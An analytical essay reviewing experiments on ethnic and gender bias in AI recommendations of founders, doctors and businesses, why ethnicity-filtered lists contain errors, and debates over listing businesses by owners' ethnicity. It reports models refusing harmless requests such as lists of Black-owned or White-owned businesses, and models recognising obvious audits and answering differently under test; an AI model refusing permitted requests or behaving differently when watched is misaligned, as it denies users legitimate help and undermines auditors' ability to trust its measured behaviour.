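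A correspondence experiment can isolate a preference because the candidates differ only in name, whereas a default list may only reflect who works in the profession. Two recent experiments on founders, together with similar tests on doctors, job applicants and patients, suggest that current models respond only weakly to ethnicity in names, and not always in the same direction.

### Startups with identical pitches

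In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) told models to act as an experienced venture capitalist. Each request gave a short pitch, such as one for an AI language-learning tool, and the founder's name, pronouns and university. The model had to decide whether to invest and, if so, how many euros.

The founders were men and women from six origin groups. Half had attended an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) and half a less prestigious one in the same country (the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Facchini sent every combination 25 times per run, making 248,400 calls to models from five providers over 13 months.

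The paper breaks down the results by origin for only one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025. The figures below are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. In September 2025, when GPT-4.1 invested about €121,000 on average, a d of 0.1 corresponded to a difference of about €3,600.

| Founder's characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
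|---|---|---|---|
| French name (vs. White American) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name (vs. White American) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish name (vs. White American) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese name (vs. White American) | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latino name (vs. White American) | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Woman (vs. man) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Elite university (vs. non-elite) | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
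| Chinese university (vs. American) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university (vs. American) | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from all five other groups more money than it gave White Americans. French names had the largest advantage, so the model was not simply favoring disadvantaged groups. A year later, only the advantage for Roma names was still clearly above zero.

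These origin figures are less certain than the number of calls suggests, because each group had only six names. Facchini generated the names with ChatGPT and did not check how people perceived them. Average investments for names of the same origin and gender had a standard deviation of about €4,600 in 2025, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.15 on each origin figure. Given that margin, the 2025 advantages for French and Roma names are probably real, the one for Kurdish names is borderline, and those for Han Chinese and Latino names could be due to chance. The experiment also had no Black founders, so it provides no evidence about the most commonly discussed request, which is for Black-owned businesses.

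A founder's university can also suggest where they come from. In 2025, founders lost more than twice as much for having studied in China as they gained for having a Han Chinese name. A prestigious Chinese degree also helped less than a prestigious American one. GPT-4.1 gave Harvard graduates about €29,000 more than Utah graduates, but it gave Tsinghua graduates less than €5,000 more than Harbin graduates.

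The preference for elite universities is the paper's most consistent finding. It appeared in all 16 runs that used the language-learning pitch, across models from all five providers. In October 2026, Facchini tested six models on six pitches, and the preference was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not call the preference unfair, because a degree from an elite university might help predict a startup's success.

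A model that prefers founders from elite universities could produce an ethnic gap even if it ignored names. In September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro funded founders from elite universities 33 percentage points more often than others. If 40 percent of White founders and 20 percent of Black founders had attended such universities, this preference would lead the model to fund White founders about 7 points more often. A correspondence experiment can't detect this gap, because it gives every group the same mix of universities.

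The other experiment on founders, *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?* (Botelho and Wang, 2026), collected 26,000 evaluations of startup pitches that differed only in the founder's name. The GPT models did not systematically give minority founders lower scores. They avoided ranking these founders last but did not make them more likely to win. That would make little difference to a user who wants a short list, since a founder who moves from tenth to seventh is still not in the top three.

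Botelho and Wang also gave GPT a pitch together with a simulated opinion from a biased human. GPT corrected for the bias more readily when the opinion referred openly to the founder's identity than when it looked like neutral business criticism, but its corrections were limited in both cases. They call the overall pattern "symbolic compliance", meaning the model suppresses overt discrimination without changing how it evaluates people.

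The second-opinion results support this interpretation better than the rankings do. A neutral judge would give founders with identical pitches the same chance of winning, so minority founders not winning more often isn't evidence of unfairness. But the weaker correction of disguised bias could matter for assistants that search the web. A restaurant review that hides a prejudice behind complaints about the "atmosphere" may influence a recommendation more than an openly racist one.

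Human investors may not have a simple bias against minority founders either. Facchini cites a field experiment, also based on names, in which investors showed slightly more interest in Asian founders and in women.

### How long a result stays true

Facchini mainly argues that a fairness audit stops being valid when the provider changes the model. Of the four models in the September 2025 test, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Google and Mistral had shut down theirs, and the platform that hosted DeepSeek V3.1 had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. An investment fund that had audited any of those three would have had to switch to a model the audit didn't cover.

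A provider can also replace a model without any action by the user. From October 8, 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but the model's answers did not mention it. Facchini calls replacing or removing a model "product drift", and uses "version drift" for changes in how a provider runs the same model, such as new safety filters or default settings.

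Facchini checked the documentation and contracts of six AI providers. Their stated notice periods for retiring a model were up to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. In the two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice instead of six. New York City, by contrast, accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year.

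Facchini concludes that a preference can persist across a class of models, even though a measurement of it describes only one model on one date. For example, DeepSeek's newer model still favored founders from elite universities, but mainly by funding them more often, while its predecessor had mainly given them more money. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought the preference had shrunk. Facchini therefore recommends auditing successive models from the same provider, recording which model gave each answer, and repeating the audit when the provider announces a change.

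The argument about replaced models is convincing, but the evidence that GPT-4.1 itself changed is weaker. Facchini sent identical prompts in both years, and the nine effects in the table, tested together, differed between the years (p = 0.005). But no single change was statistically significant after Facchini allowed for the small number of names and the number of comparisons, and the 2025 records don't confirm which model answered. Facchini also developed the theory after collecting both sets of data.

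Some models varied over much shorter periods. Between September and October 2026, the elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's drop may be ordinary fluctuation, because its figure had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the September run. Facchini repeated each run only once, which is not enough to distinguish a lasting change from fluctuation.

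An auditor of founder lists should repeat the test over several weeks and publish the dates and exact model names. Results for chat apps may go out of date even sooner, since users often can't choose a fixed version.

### Choices among doctors and other people

*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* tested how models choose among invented family doctors. Each request showed a model five profiles and asked it to choose one and give a brief reason. The researchers randomly assigned the ratings, reviews, fees, experience and names so they could estimate the effect of each separately. Six small open models and GPT-4o mini, all now dated, gave 40,068 usable answers.

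A model that ignored the profiles would choose each doctor 20 percent of the time. The table gives the average change in a doctor's chance of being chosen.

| Change to the profile | Change in the chance of selection |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 points |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 points |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 points |
| Fifth on the list instead of first | −6.2 points |
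| South Asian name instead of White | +2.9 points |
| Hispanic name instead of White | +2.8 points |
| Woman's name instead of man's | +2.5 points |
| Black name instead of White | +1.3 points |
| East Asian name instead of White | +0.3 points (not significant) |

The models slightly favored women and most of the minority groups. A Hispanic or South Asian name helped about as much as a $14 discount on the visit, while the higher rating helped as much as a $157 discount. The advantages of being Hispanic and being a woman added up, and the models chose Hispanic women 5.7 percentage points more often than White men.

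Gender and ethnicity were each mentioned in at most 0.03 percent of the models' explanations. The omission may not have been deceptive, since an explanation of one or two sentences has room only for the main factors, and most did mention the rating. But anyone who checked for bias by reading the explanations would have missed it.

The tilt may come partly from particular names rather than from ethnicity. The researchers used several names for each combination of gender and ethnicity and expected models to treat them alike, but selection rates differed clearly between names in the same group. A model may select a name more often because it is more familiar, for instance, so the figures for ethnic groups are only approximate.

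A small pilot with four newer Claude models produced larger gaps. The models chose doctors with East Asian names 31 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 19 percent for White names and 9 to 13 percent for Black names. All four models saw the same 50 sets of doctors, so they may have agreed because the doctors with East Asian names happened to have better ratings or lower fees in those sets. The researchers treat the pilot as exploratory.

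*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found almost no ethnic preference. Rozado asked 20 models to choose between two people in situations such as a promotion, a mortgage application or a request for venture funding. The two people's documents differed, but he presented each pair twice, swapping the ethnic labels the second time, so that a stronger document could not help one group overall.

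When the documents included both a stated ethnicity and a matching name, the models chose White candidates slightly less often than the others. If all four groups appeared equally often and the other three did equally well, the reported effect size would mean that the models chose White candidates about 47 percent of the time and the others about 51 percent. When Rozado removed the stated ethnicity and left the names, the models chose candidates from each group at roughly equal rates. These figures combine 12 situations, so a preference specific to entrepreneurs could be larger or smaller.

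The order of the candidates mattered more. In Rozado's experiments on gender, models chose the first person listed 57.2 percent of the time, and he found similar effects in his experiments on ethnicity. If an auditor always listed the White candidate first, a preference for the first position could therefore look like a preference for White people. Order could also matter outside experiments if an assistant reads a directory or a page of search results from the top.

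### Why the results conflict

An older experiment found discrimination in the opposite direction. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, for example when negotiating the price of a car. The advice systematically disadvantaged people with names associated with racial minorities and women, especially names associated with Black women. The pattern held across 42 versions of the prompts.

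Newer training may have reduced this bias or even reversed it. But the experiments also tested different decisions, so it is hard to tell whether the change comes from the models. A model suggesting a price for a named seller's car might make assumptions about the seller's wealth, while a model choosing a doctor has less to assume because the profiles already give fees and ratings.

The form of the question might also matter. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalized some of these applicants when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and changed only the applicant's name.

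None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, so the reversal did not appear in their results. This null result is more informative than most, because they also planted artificial disparities in the data and showed that their method tracked the size of those disparities. Such checks are rare, according to *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a résumé audit of three models.

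Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models nearly always recognized an obvious audit. When two applications were otherwise identical, the models declared a tie, whether the difference was race or a hobby. Comparing otherwise identical founders side by side may therefore show only how models behave when they recognize a test. Facchini reduced this risk by showing one founder per request, and Rozado by using different documents, but the models may still have recognized the tests.

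Names may also be too weak a signal of race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They indicated whether the user was Black or White through a name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. When they asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99 percent of the time from an explicit statement but only 9 to 36 percent from names. A name-based experiment can find equal treatment because the model did not associate the names with the intended group.

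The choice of cue could reverse the result. In eight of the nine model-task combinations, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another showed an advantage for White users, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time. These cues described the person asking for advice, so the figures may not apply to founders on a list.

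Weak signals would explain why Rozado's small difference disappeared when only names remained. Young and Matthews (2026) found a similar pattern in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, for which they asked 17 models to assess invented patients. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But when the prompt stated race, most versions of the models rated Black patients' pain very slightly higher than White patients', and the shift was weaker when only a name signaled race. Weak signals can't be the whole explanation, however, because the doctor experiment found a tilt using names alone.

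A single name can also create an apparent bias. In an earlier part of Young and Matthews' research, the model Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than White men's. Most of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker, which had the lowest average pain rating of all 16 names. If the researchers had used only that name for White men, they might have reported a general bias. The difference was only about a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale, and they did not test it statistically.

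The recent experiments give little reason to expect that current models strongly penalize founders for minority names when everything else is equal. Some evidence suggests a small advantage instead, most clearly in the doctor experiment, but that experiment tested mostly small, old models. Differences in the model, the names and the wording could easily shift a preference by a few percentage points, which would be enough to explain the conflicting results.

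### Choosing from a supplied list

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the candidates, but an assistant asked to "List ten fintech startups" has to find them first. A founder it doesn't find can't benefit from any bias in their favor when it chooses among candidates.

Suppose 16 percent of a city's restaurants are Black-owned, but they are half as likely as others to come up as candidates. They would then make up just under 9 percent of the candidates. If the assistant favored them as much as the models in the doctor experiment favored Black names, they would still get only just over 9 percent of the recommendations. A correspondence experiment on the second stage would measure a small bias in favor of Black owners, even though their restaurants' share of the recommendations was far below their share of the city's restaurants.

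A restaurant's listing often gives its food, prices and reviews but not its owner, so the assistant has no name to react to. When a page does identify the owner's group, it may use a label such as "Black-owned". Experiments that state a person's ethnicity may therefore be more relevant to business lists than those that rely on names, though a label could affect a business differently from a job candidate.

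Real founders also differ in more than their names. Well-known founders have press coverage, past companies and investors that the model may have learned about in training. Attaching invented names to a standard pitch removes those differences and isolates the effect of the name. Open lists of scholars can't isolate that effect, because they show who appears but not why.

A better test for founders would cover both the search and the model's choice of which results to list. Researchers could create several hundred web pages about invented startups and let an assistant search them to answer ordinary requests. They would randomly vary the founder's name on some pages and a label such as "Latino-owned" on others, and keep the rest of each page the same. For each startup, they would record whether the search found its page and whether the assistant then listed it, which would suggest where any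 gap arose. The test would not cover lists that a model writes from memory, because the invented startups would not be in its training data.

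## Explanations for errors in lists for a named group

Espín-Noboa and Méndez found that models named fewer real physicists when the request specified an ethnic group, but their experiment doesn't establish why. Nobody seems to have explained such errors in lists of founders either. Six causes are plausible, and several could affect the same list. Researchers have studied most of them separately, usually with questions about celebrities or facts from Wikipedia.

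### Recalling names from a fact

A language model can often state a fact about a person but fail to name the person when given the fact. Suppose its training text contains the sentence "Ana Ruiz is a Mexican American engineer who founded a payments company." The model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so this sentence makes "Mexican American" more likely after "Ana Ruiz". It does little to make "Ana Ruiz" more likely after "a Mexican American founder", which is the link the model needs when a user asks for founders from that group.

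*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can recall a fact in the reverse of the order they learned it, by training GPT-3 on facts about fictitious people. Given a description, the model produced the right name 96.7 percent of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but never if they had put the name first. In the second case, the right name was no more likely than a random one. The effect was weaker for facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries was enough.

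Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more training text doesn't fully solve the problem, because many facts are rare even in trillions of words. They got much better results on reversed questions by also training models on text in reverse order, with names left intact.

Newer models have less trouble recalling facts in reverse. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to where the fact appeared and asked for the missing piece. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it recalled 82.9 percent in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse. Letting it reason before answering cut the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did clearly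 worse in reverse. So the models had stored the connection but struggled to produce the name.

Questions that call for a list are harder. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 65B questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" About 17 percent of the names it listed were right, but when they asked about each person separately, about 70 percent of the answers were right. ChatGPT also listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, then correctly answered "Chicago" when asked where she was born.

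Newer models still produced poor lists from memory in a 2026 test. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, gave 34 models 9,045 questions whose answers were lists of three to ten items from Wikipedia tables. Without search or extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong items. Reasoning raised the scores, though less on the questions that also asked for details about each item.

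Reversal affects every group, so it doesn't explain why accuracy fell most for Black physicists. It may be less of a problem for Black-owned restaurants, because a directory headed "Black-owned restaurants in Atlanta" gives the description before the names. To test this explanation, an auditor could ask an assistant who founded each qualifying firm it left out and how the founder identifies. If the assistant usually couldn't answer, the omissions probably came from missing facts rather than reversal.

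### Firms with few records

When only a few pages mention a firm, a model may store no facts about the founder, or store them too weakly to recall.

Calderon and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-viewed. But without reasoning first, it could recall only 63.3 percent of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for the obscure facts and 11 for the popular ones.

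A two-person lender is less prominent than the subject of even an obscure Wikipedia page. For most small firms, the model probably never stored the founder's ethnicity, so reasoning cannot recover it. The problem may be worse for requests about some origins. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that models did worst on African and Asian topics, which they attribute to thinner coverage in the training text. However, 78 percent of their questions concerned the United States, so the African and Asian results rest on far fewer questions.

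A lack of records explains omissions more directly than it explains wrong entries. Default lists often omit restaurants with few reviews, but an assistant could leave them out without listing anything false. If sparse records also caused the wrong entries, lists of Black-owned and White-owned firms with similar press coverage should be equally accurate, so a remaining gap would suggest another cause.

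### Requests for more names than exist

A fixed list length can force errors. If 60 firms qualify and the user asks for 100, at most 60 percent of a full list can be right. In practice accuracy is often lower, because the model can't name every qualifying firm. If it lists 40 of the 60 and fills the remaining places with firms that don't qualify, accuracy is 40 percent. If it stops after those 40, accuracy is 100 percent and the list covers 67 percent of the qualifying firms.

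This limit applies to attribute accuracy, so it can't by itself explain why existence accuracy fell when the request was for Black physicists.

*HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark for false statements by language models, tests an extreme version of the problem by asking models to list items that meet an impossible condition. It counts every item that isn't on a predefined valid list as a hallucination. An auditor could do the same by asking for a type of business that no member of the named group owns in a particular town.

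The evidence on list length is mixed. In the 43-model study of scholars, asking for ten names instead of one lowered the share of names in the right field by about 42 percentage points. Most of those fields have far more than ten scholars, so the models ran out of names they could recall even though more existed. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that length had only a modest effect, but their questions mostly ask which items meet a condition without saying how many to list, so a model can stop when it runs out of answers.

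An auditor could ask for lists of 5, 20 and 100 firms from a group with about 60 qualifying firms. If errors come mainly from a shortage of qualifying firms, accuracy should fall sharply only on the longest list. If the list of five is as inaccurate as the list of 100, the errors have another cause.

### Invented names

When a model has no suitable founder to name, it can still write a name that sounds right. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows that models favor certain names when they invent people. The researchers asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for fictional experts. When asked for one person, Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" in 66 percent of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93 percent. When asked for two people, Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" together 23 percent of the time.

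Later Claude models reused names less often. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in only 3 of Claude Opus 4.7's 30 answers (10 percent). But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that newer models still reuse certain names, some of them across languages, such as Gemini Flash Lite's "Elias".

One of Brzozowski and Chung's prompts asked for the two co-founders of a fictional biotech startup, but none asked for real founders. The experiment therefore shows which names models invent when told to, not how often they invent people when a user wants facts. It does suggest that invented founders are hard to spot because their names fit the group requested. "Elena Vasquez" would look plausible on a list of Latina founders, as would "Amara Okafor", another name Claude often used, on a list of Nigerian founders.

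To test for invention, an auditor could collect the founders' names that match no record and count how many are names the model is known to produce unusually often. If the share were much higher than among real founders, that would be good evidence of invention. But if a manual search showed that most of the unmatched founders were real people missing from the records, invention would not be the main problem.

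### Guessing ethnicity from names

An assistant may find a real firm and its founder's name but nothing about how the founder identifies. If it guesses from the name, most of the firms it selects may not belong on the list, even when this method sounds fairly accurate.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 firms, or 3 percent, have a founder from the named group. The guess correctly flags half of them (150) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,700 (485). Only about 24 percent of the 635 flagged firms qualify. The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions.

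| Firms that qualify | Qualifying firms caught | Other firms wrongly flagged | Flagged firms that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | 5% | 24% |
| 3% | 100% | 5% | 38% |
| 3% | 50% | 1% | 61% |
| 16% | 50% | 5% | 66% |

When a group is small, excluding firms that don't qualify matters more than finding every firm that does. The same way of guessing which firms qualify works much better where the group is larger, as with Black-owned restaurants, so accuracy on restaurants wouldn't predict accuracy on fintech firms.

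There is no direct evidence that assistants guess ethnicity from names when asked for founders from a particular group. The physicist experiment can't show this, because its prompts asked for names associated with each group. To test for it, an auditor could give an assistant profiles of invented firms with no information about ethnicity, then swap the founders' names. If the assistant selected the same firms after the swap, or declined to select any, it wouldn't be guessing from names.

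### Safety training

Developers train assistants to refuse requests that would help someone discriminate. An assistant may mistake a harmless request for Black-owned restaurants for racial filtering. Some models treated a request for physicists with "perceived black names" this way. In that experiment, ethical objections made up a larger share of refusals among models that reason before answering. More reasoning may therefore improve recall but also lead to more objections.

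Safety training can lead a model to refuse a request for a list. It could also cause wrong entries if it made the model reluctant to list people from only one group. Gemini's 2024 list of White Americans that included Martin Luther King Jr. may be an example.

Berglund and colleagues considered whether GPT-4 failed to identify celebrities from their parents because OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about individuals. To check, they tested Llama models that had not had such training. Those models also identified celebrities' parents far more often than they identified celebrities from their parents, so such training can't be the whole explanation.

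Researchers could run a similar comparison for founders by having an open model continue a list headed "Black-owned fintech firms" before and after safety training. If the model made the same errors both times, safety training would not be the cause.

### What web search fixes

Web search can give the model a page that connects the founder, the firm and the group. Berglund and colleagues found that models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. In the ListQA test, giving nine models the relevant Wikipedia page raised their scores by 34 to 65 points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6 to 84.7, but the smallest model reached only 37.6, so weak models still made many mistakes even when given the page.

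The table gives the likely effect of search on each cause. Only the first row has strong experimental support.

| Cause | Likely effect of web search |
|---|---|
| Recalling names from a fact | Mostly solves it when a page names the founder and the group |
| Few records | Helps if the firm has a useful page, but not if it has none |
| More names requested than exist | Finds more qualifying firms, but can't create a supply |
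| Invented names | Reduces them, but invented people also appear on web pages |
| Guessing from names | Helps only if a page says how the founder identifies |
| Safety training | Probably leaves refusals in place |

The ListQA result is a best case because the researchers supplied the right page. For physicists, search improved accuracy only slightly, if at all. A user who wants every Latina-founded startup in Texas needs an assistant that can combine information from many pages and decide when to stop searching.

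*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 900 research questions, many of which required complete lists. The best agent, Gemini Deep Research, gave an exactly correct answer 66 percent of the time. In another 10 percent of cases it found every correct item but added wrong ones, and in about 14 percent it found only some of the correct items. Agents often missed obscure items; in searches for founders, these would probably be small firms. GPT-5 Pro did about equally well overall, but on one question it found the right spreadsheet, couldn't open it and stopped trying.

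Agents did far worse in Lan, Zhu and colleagues' *DeepWideSearch* (2025), which required them to find many items and research each one through several steps. The agents' average success rate was 2.39 percent. The task is more like checking the founders of a hundred firms than reading a single directory. The agents are more than a year old, though, and newer ones probably do better.

*PeopleSearchBench* (2026) is closer to the subject because it covers searches for people, such as a search for all the co-founders of a given company. It checks each person on a list against every condition in the request. Claude Code, a general assistant with web search, scored 54 out of 100 for relevance. A specialized product from Lessie, the company behind the benchmark, scored highest, at about 70.

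Its measure of coverage would be too lenient for founders' ethnicity, because it counts a person as qualified if they meet at least half of the conditions. In a request for Black-founded American fintech firms, the White founder of an American fintech firm would count because they meet two of the three conditions.

Asking the assistant to cite a page for each founder would let the user check the list, but the cited page may itself be false. Brzozowski and Chung found names the models tend to use on websites that presented them as faculty, clinic staff and satisfied customers. beSpacific's *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) reposts a 404 Media report about Research Gold, a company whose website named an "Elena Vasquez" as its founder. The company removed her after 404 Media published an earlier story about it. Real people also have that name. An assistant that trusted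 the website could have listed the company as Latina-founded and given a working link.

For each entry, an assistant should ideally cite a company register to show that the firm exists and the founder's own statement of how they identify.

### Checking each entry separately

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested using what a model can recall about individual people to correct its lists. The model wrote a list, wrote questions to check it, answered them without seeing the list, and then revised it. On the birthplace questions, the share of correct names rose from 17 to 36 percent.

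Most of the gain came from deleting names, which shrank the average list from 3.5 names to about one. The number of wrong names fell by 77 percent, but the number of correct names also fell by 36 percent. The shorter list is better for a journalist who needs one reliable contact, but worse for someone compiling a directory.

On a harder set of lists, accuracy was 22 percent when the checks were open questions and 19 percent when they were yes/no questions. ChatGPT also tended to agree with the statement in a yes/no question, true or not. "Who founded this company, and how do they describe their background?" is therefore probably a better check than "Is this company Black-founded?"

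These experiments used a 2023 model, so the percentages are out of date. The multiple-choice results from Calderon and colleagues suggest that newer models still recognize some names they can't produce, which is why the assistant should check each entry separately. But checking from memory can't help if the model has stored nothing about a firm, because the second answer would also be a guess. For small firms, the assistant should search the web for each entry separately. Nobody seems to have measured how much this improves lists of founders.

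### Short lists and a stated criterion

When there are too few matching firms to fill a list, the only direct remedy is to allow a shorter one. The user can ask for "up to ten" firms and tell the assistant to leave out any it can't confirm. The list will then miss more firms that do match, especially those whose founders say little about themselves online.

Some benchmarks discourage short lists. ListQA gives no credit for declining to answer. *PeopleSearchBench* measures relevance against an ideal list of ten people, so a list of three people who meet every condition would score 47, while a list of ten who each meet half the conditions would score 50. A developer optimizing for that score would favor the worse list. Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by counting an answer as fully correct only if it has no missing or extra items.

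Another kind of error occurs when the assistant and the user understand "Black-founded" differently. If the assistant stated its criterion, the user could see the difference. Language models can probably state their criteria reliably. *PeopleSearchBench* had a model split 30 requests into separate conditions five times each, and the results had the same meaning 94.7 percent of the time. This doesn't show that stating the conditions makes the entries more accurate, and nobody seems to have tested that for founders.

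## Arguments and rules about listing people and businesses by ethnic group

Even an accurate list of Black-owned or Jewish-owned businesses can be controversial. People disagree about whether an assistant should treat every group's request alike, whether it should consider owners' ethnicity when nobody asks, and when it may label a living person by ethnicity. Inaccurate lists can also be unfair if their errors affect some groups more than others. AI companies and governments have rules relevant to these disputes, but none of the rules discussed below directly addresses lists of businesses by the owners' ethnicity.

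### When one group's list has more errors

Suppose 10 percent of the entries are wrong when users ask an assistant for White-owned accountants, and 30 percent are wrong when they ask for Black-owned ones. The argument that this is unfair starts from the idea that an assistant offers everyone the same service. People who want Black-owned firms get less accurate lists through no fault of their own. Many of them are probably Black, so the errors mostly affect Black users.

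One can object that the errors come from the records. A librarian who finds fewer good sources on one topic than on another hasn't wronged anybody. Making the White-owned list worse would close the gap, but it wouldn't help anyone.

But unlike the librarian's shelves, the assistant's effort is something the provider controls. If searching for each founder's own statement reduces errors, the assistant can search more for the list that needs it. It can also warn the user that this list is less reliable. It is unfair for the provider to leave the gap in the records alone if it knows about the gap and could easily narrow it, even though the gap isn't its fault.

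Users and founders suffer from different errors:

| Error | Harm to the user | Harm to founders |
|---|---|---|
| Invented firm | Wasted time | A real firm loses a place on the list |
| Real firm, wrong group | Money goes to a business the user didn't mean to support | The assistant misdescribes the owner, and a qualifying firm loses a place |
| Qualifying firm left out | Less choice, which the user rarely notices | Lost customers |

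Reducing the harm of mislabeling people can increase the harm of leaving out firms that qualify. Suppose 100 firms in a city qualify, and 60 of the owners have publicly said how they identify. An assistant that requires such a statement will seldom mislabel anyone, but it will leave out the other 40 firms. If it accepts weaker evidence, it will include some of the 40, along with firms that don't qualify.

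Equal accuracy doesn't give founders an equal chance of being listed. Suppose a city has 40 Black-owned accounting firms and 400 White-owned ones, and an assistant lists ten firms for each group, eight of them correct. Both lists are 80 percent accurate, but the first includes 20 percent of the Black-owned firms and the second includes only 2 percent of the White-owned firms.

The stricter standard of evidence seems better for most requests, because a false statement about a named person is usually worse than an omission. The assistant should then tell the user that the list is incomplete and ideally link to a directory where owners can add themselves.

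### Black-owned and White-owned

The case for an assistant listing White-owned restaurants if it lists Black-owned ones is that it usually can't tell why someone is asking. If it refuses only the request for White-owned restaurants, it infers a bad motive from a single word. Such requests can have ordinary purposes. For example, an economist comparing loan terms for Black-owned and White-owned firms needs both lists, and so does anyone auditing the assistant. Few people would object to a request for restaurants with Italian owners, although most of those owners count as White in the census.

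The case for treating requests for Black-owned and White-owned businesses differently depends on purpose and history. Many customers look for Black-owned firms to help repair the damage done by lenders, landlords and other customers who long excluded Black owners. White owners as a group did not face that exclusion. They also own most American firms, so someone who doesn't specify a group will probably get mostly White-owned firms. A preference for White-owned businesses has also often been used to exclude other people.

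Gemini gave a version of this argument when Fox Business tested it in 2024. Asked for images celebrating White people's achievements, it replied that the media had long favored White people and that focusing on them alone risked "perpetuating that imbalance". Asked for a written account of the same achievements, it answered that focusing on any one racial group could be problematic. Unlike the argument from history, this reason doesn't explain why the answers differed, because it would apply equally to Black, Asian and Hispanic people, whose achievements Gemini described without any disclaimer.

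But history only explains why fewer people need a White-owned list. It doesn't show that giving the list to a particular user would do any harm. A rule that permits lists only for historically excluded groups is also a poor way to prevent harm. It would permit a list of Jewish-owned shops, since Jewish people are a minority with a long history of exclusion, and that list is much easier to misuse than a list of White-owned shops.

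The better rule is to answer requests about any group unless the context shows an intention to harm or exclude people. The answers may still differ between groups because the available evidence differs. Neither Google's owner labels nor minority-supplier certificates cover White owners, so an assistant would have to guess the ethnicity of most of them. It could reasonably say that it can confirm only a few, list those, and offer the census totals. Meta AI's refusal was different because its stated reason, that whiteness is a social construct, was an objection to the request rather than a lack of evidence.

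### The default list

When a request names no group, an assistant could make its list mirror the population, give each group equal space, or ignore the owners' ethnicity. Suppose Black people own 3 percent of a city's fintech firms, and the assistant gives many users lists of ten.

| Policy | Black-owned firms per list, on average | How often each one appears, compared with other firms |
|---|---|---|
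| Mirror the population | 0.3 | Equally often |
| Split the list equally between Black-owned and other firms | 5 | About 32 times as often |
| Ignore ethnicity | Depends on reviews, websites and so on | Depends on the same things |

Supporters of mirroring can point out that assistants now send many customers to businesses. If assistants consistently give a group less than its share of recommendations, they may widen an existing gap. But it is unclear which population the list should mirror, since the Black-owned share of American firms more than triples if the count includes firms without employees. The assistant would also need to know every owner's ethnicity, even if the owner has never mentioned it.

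An equal split makes small groups visible and gives users variety. Jack Krawczyk, a senior director at Google, defended a similar approach to pictures. He told Fox Business that it is generally good for Gemini to show a wide range of people because people around the world use it, but conceded that it was "missing the mark" in the historical pictures that had caused the controversy. The argument is weaker for business lists because each place on a list of ten restaurants goes to one real business instead of another, while nobody loses anything when an imaginary person in a picture is Asian rather than White.

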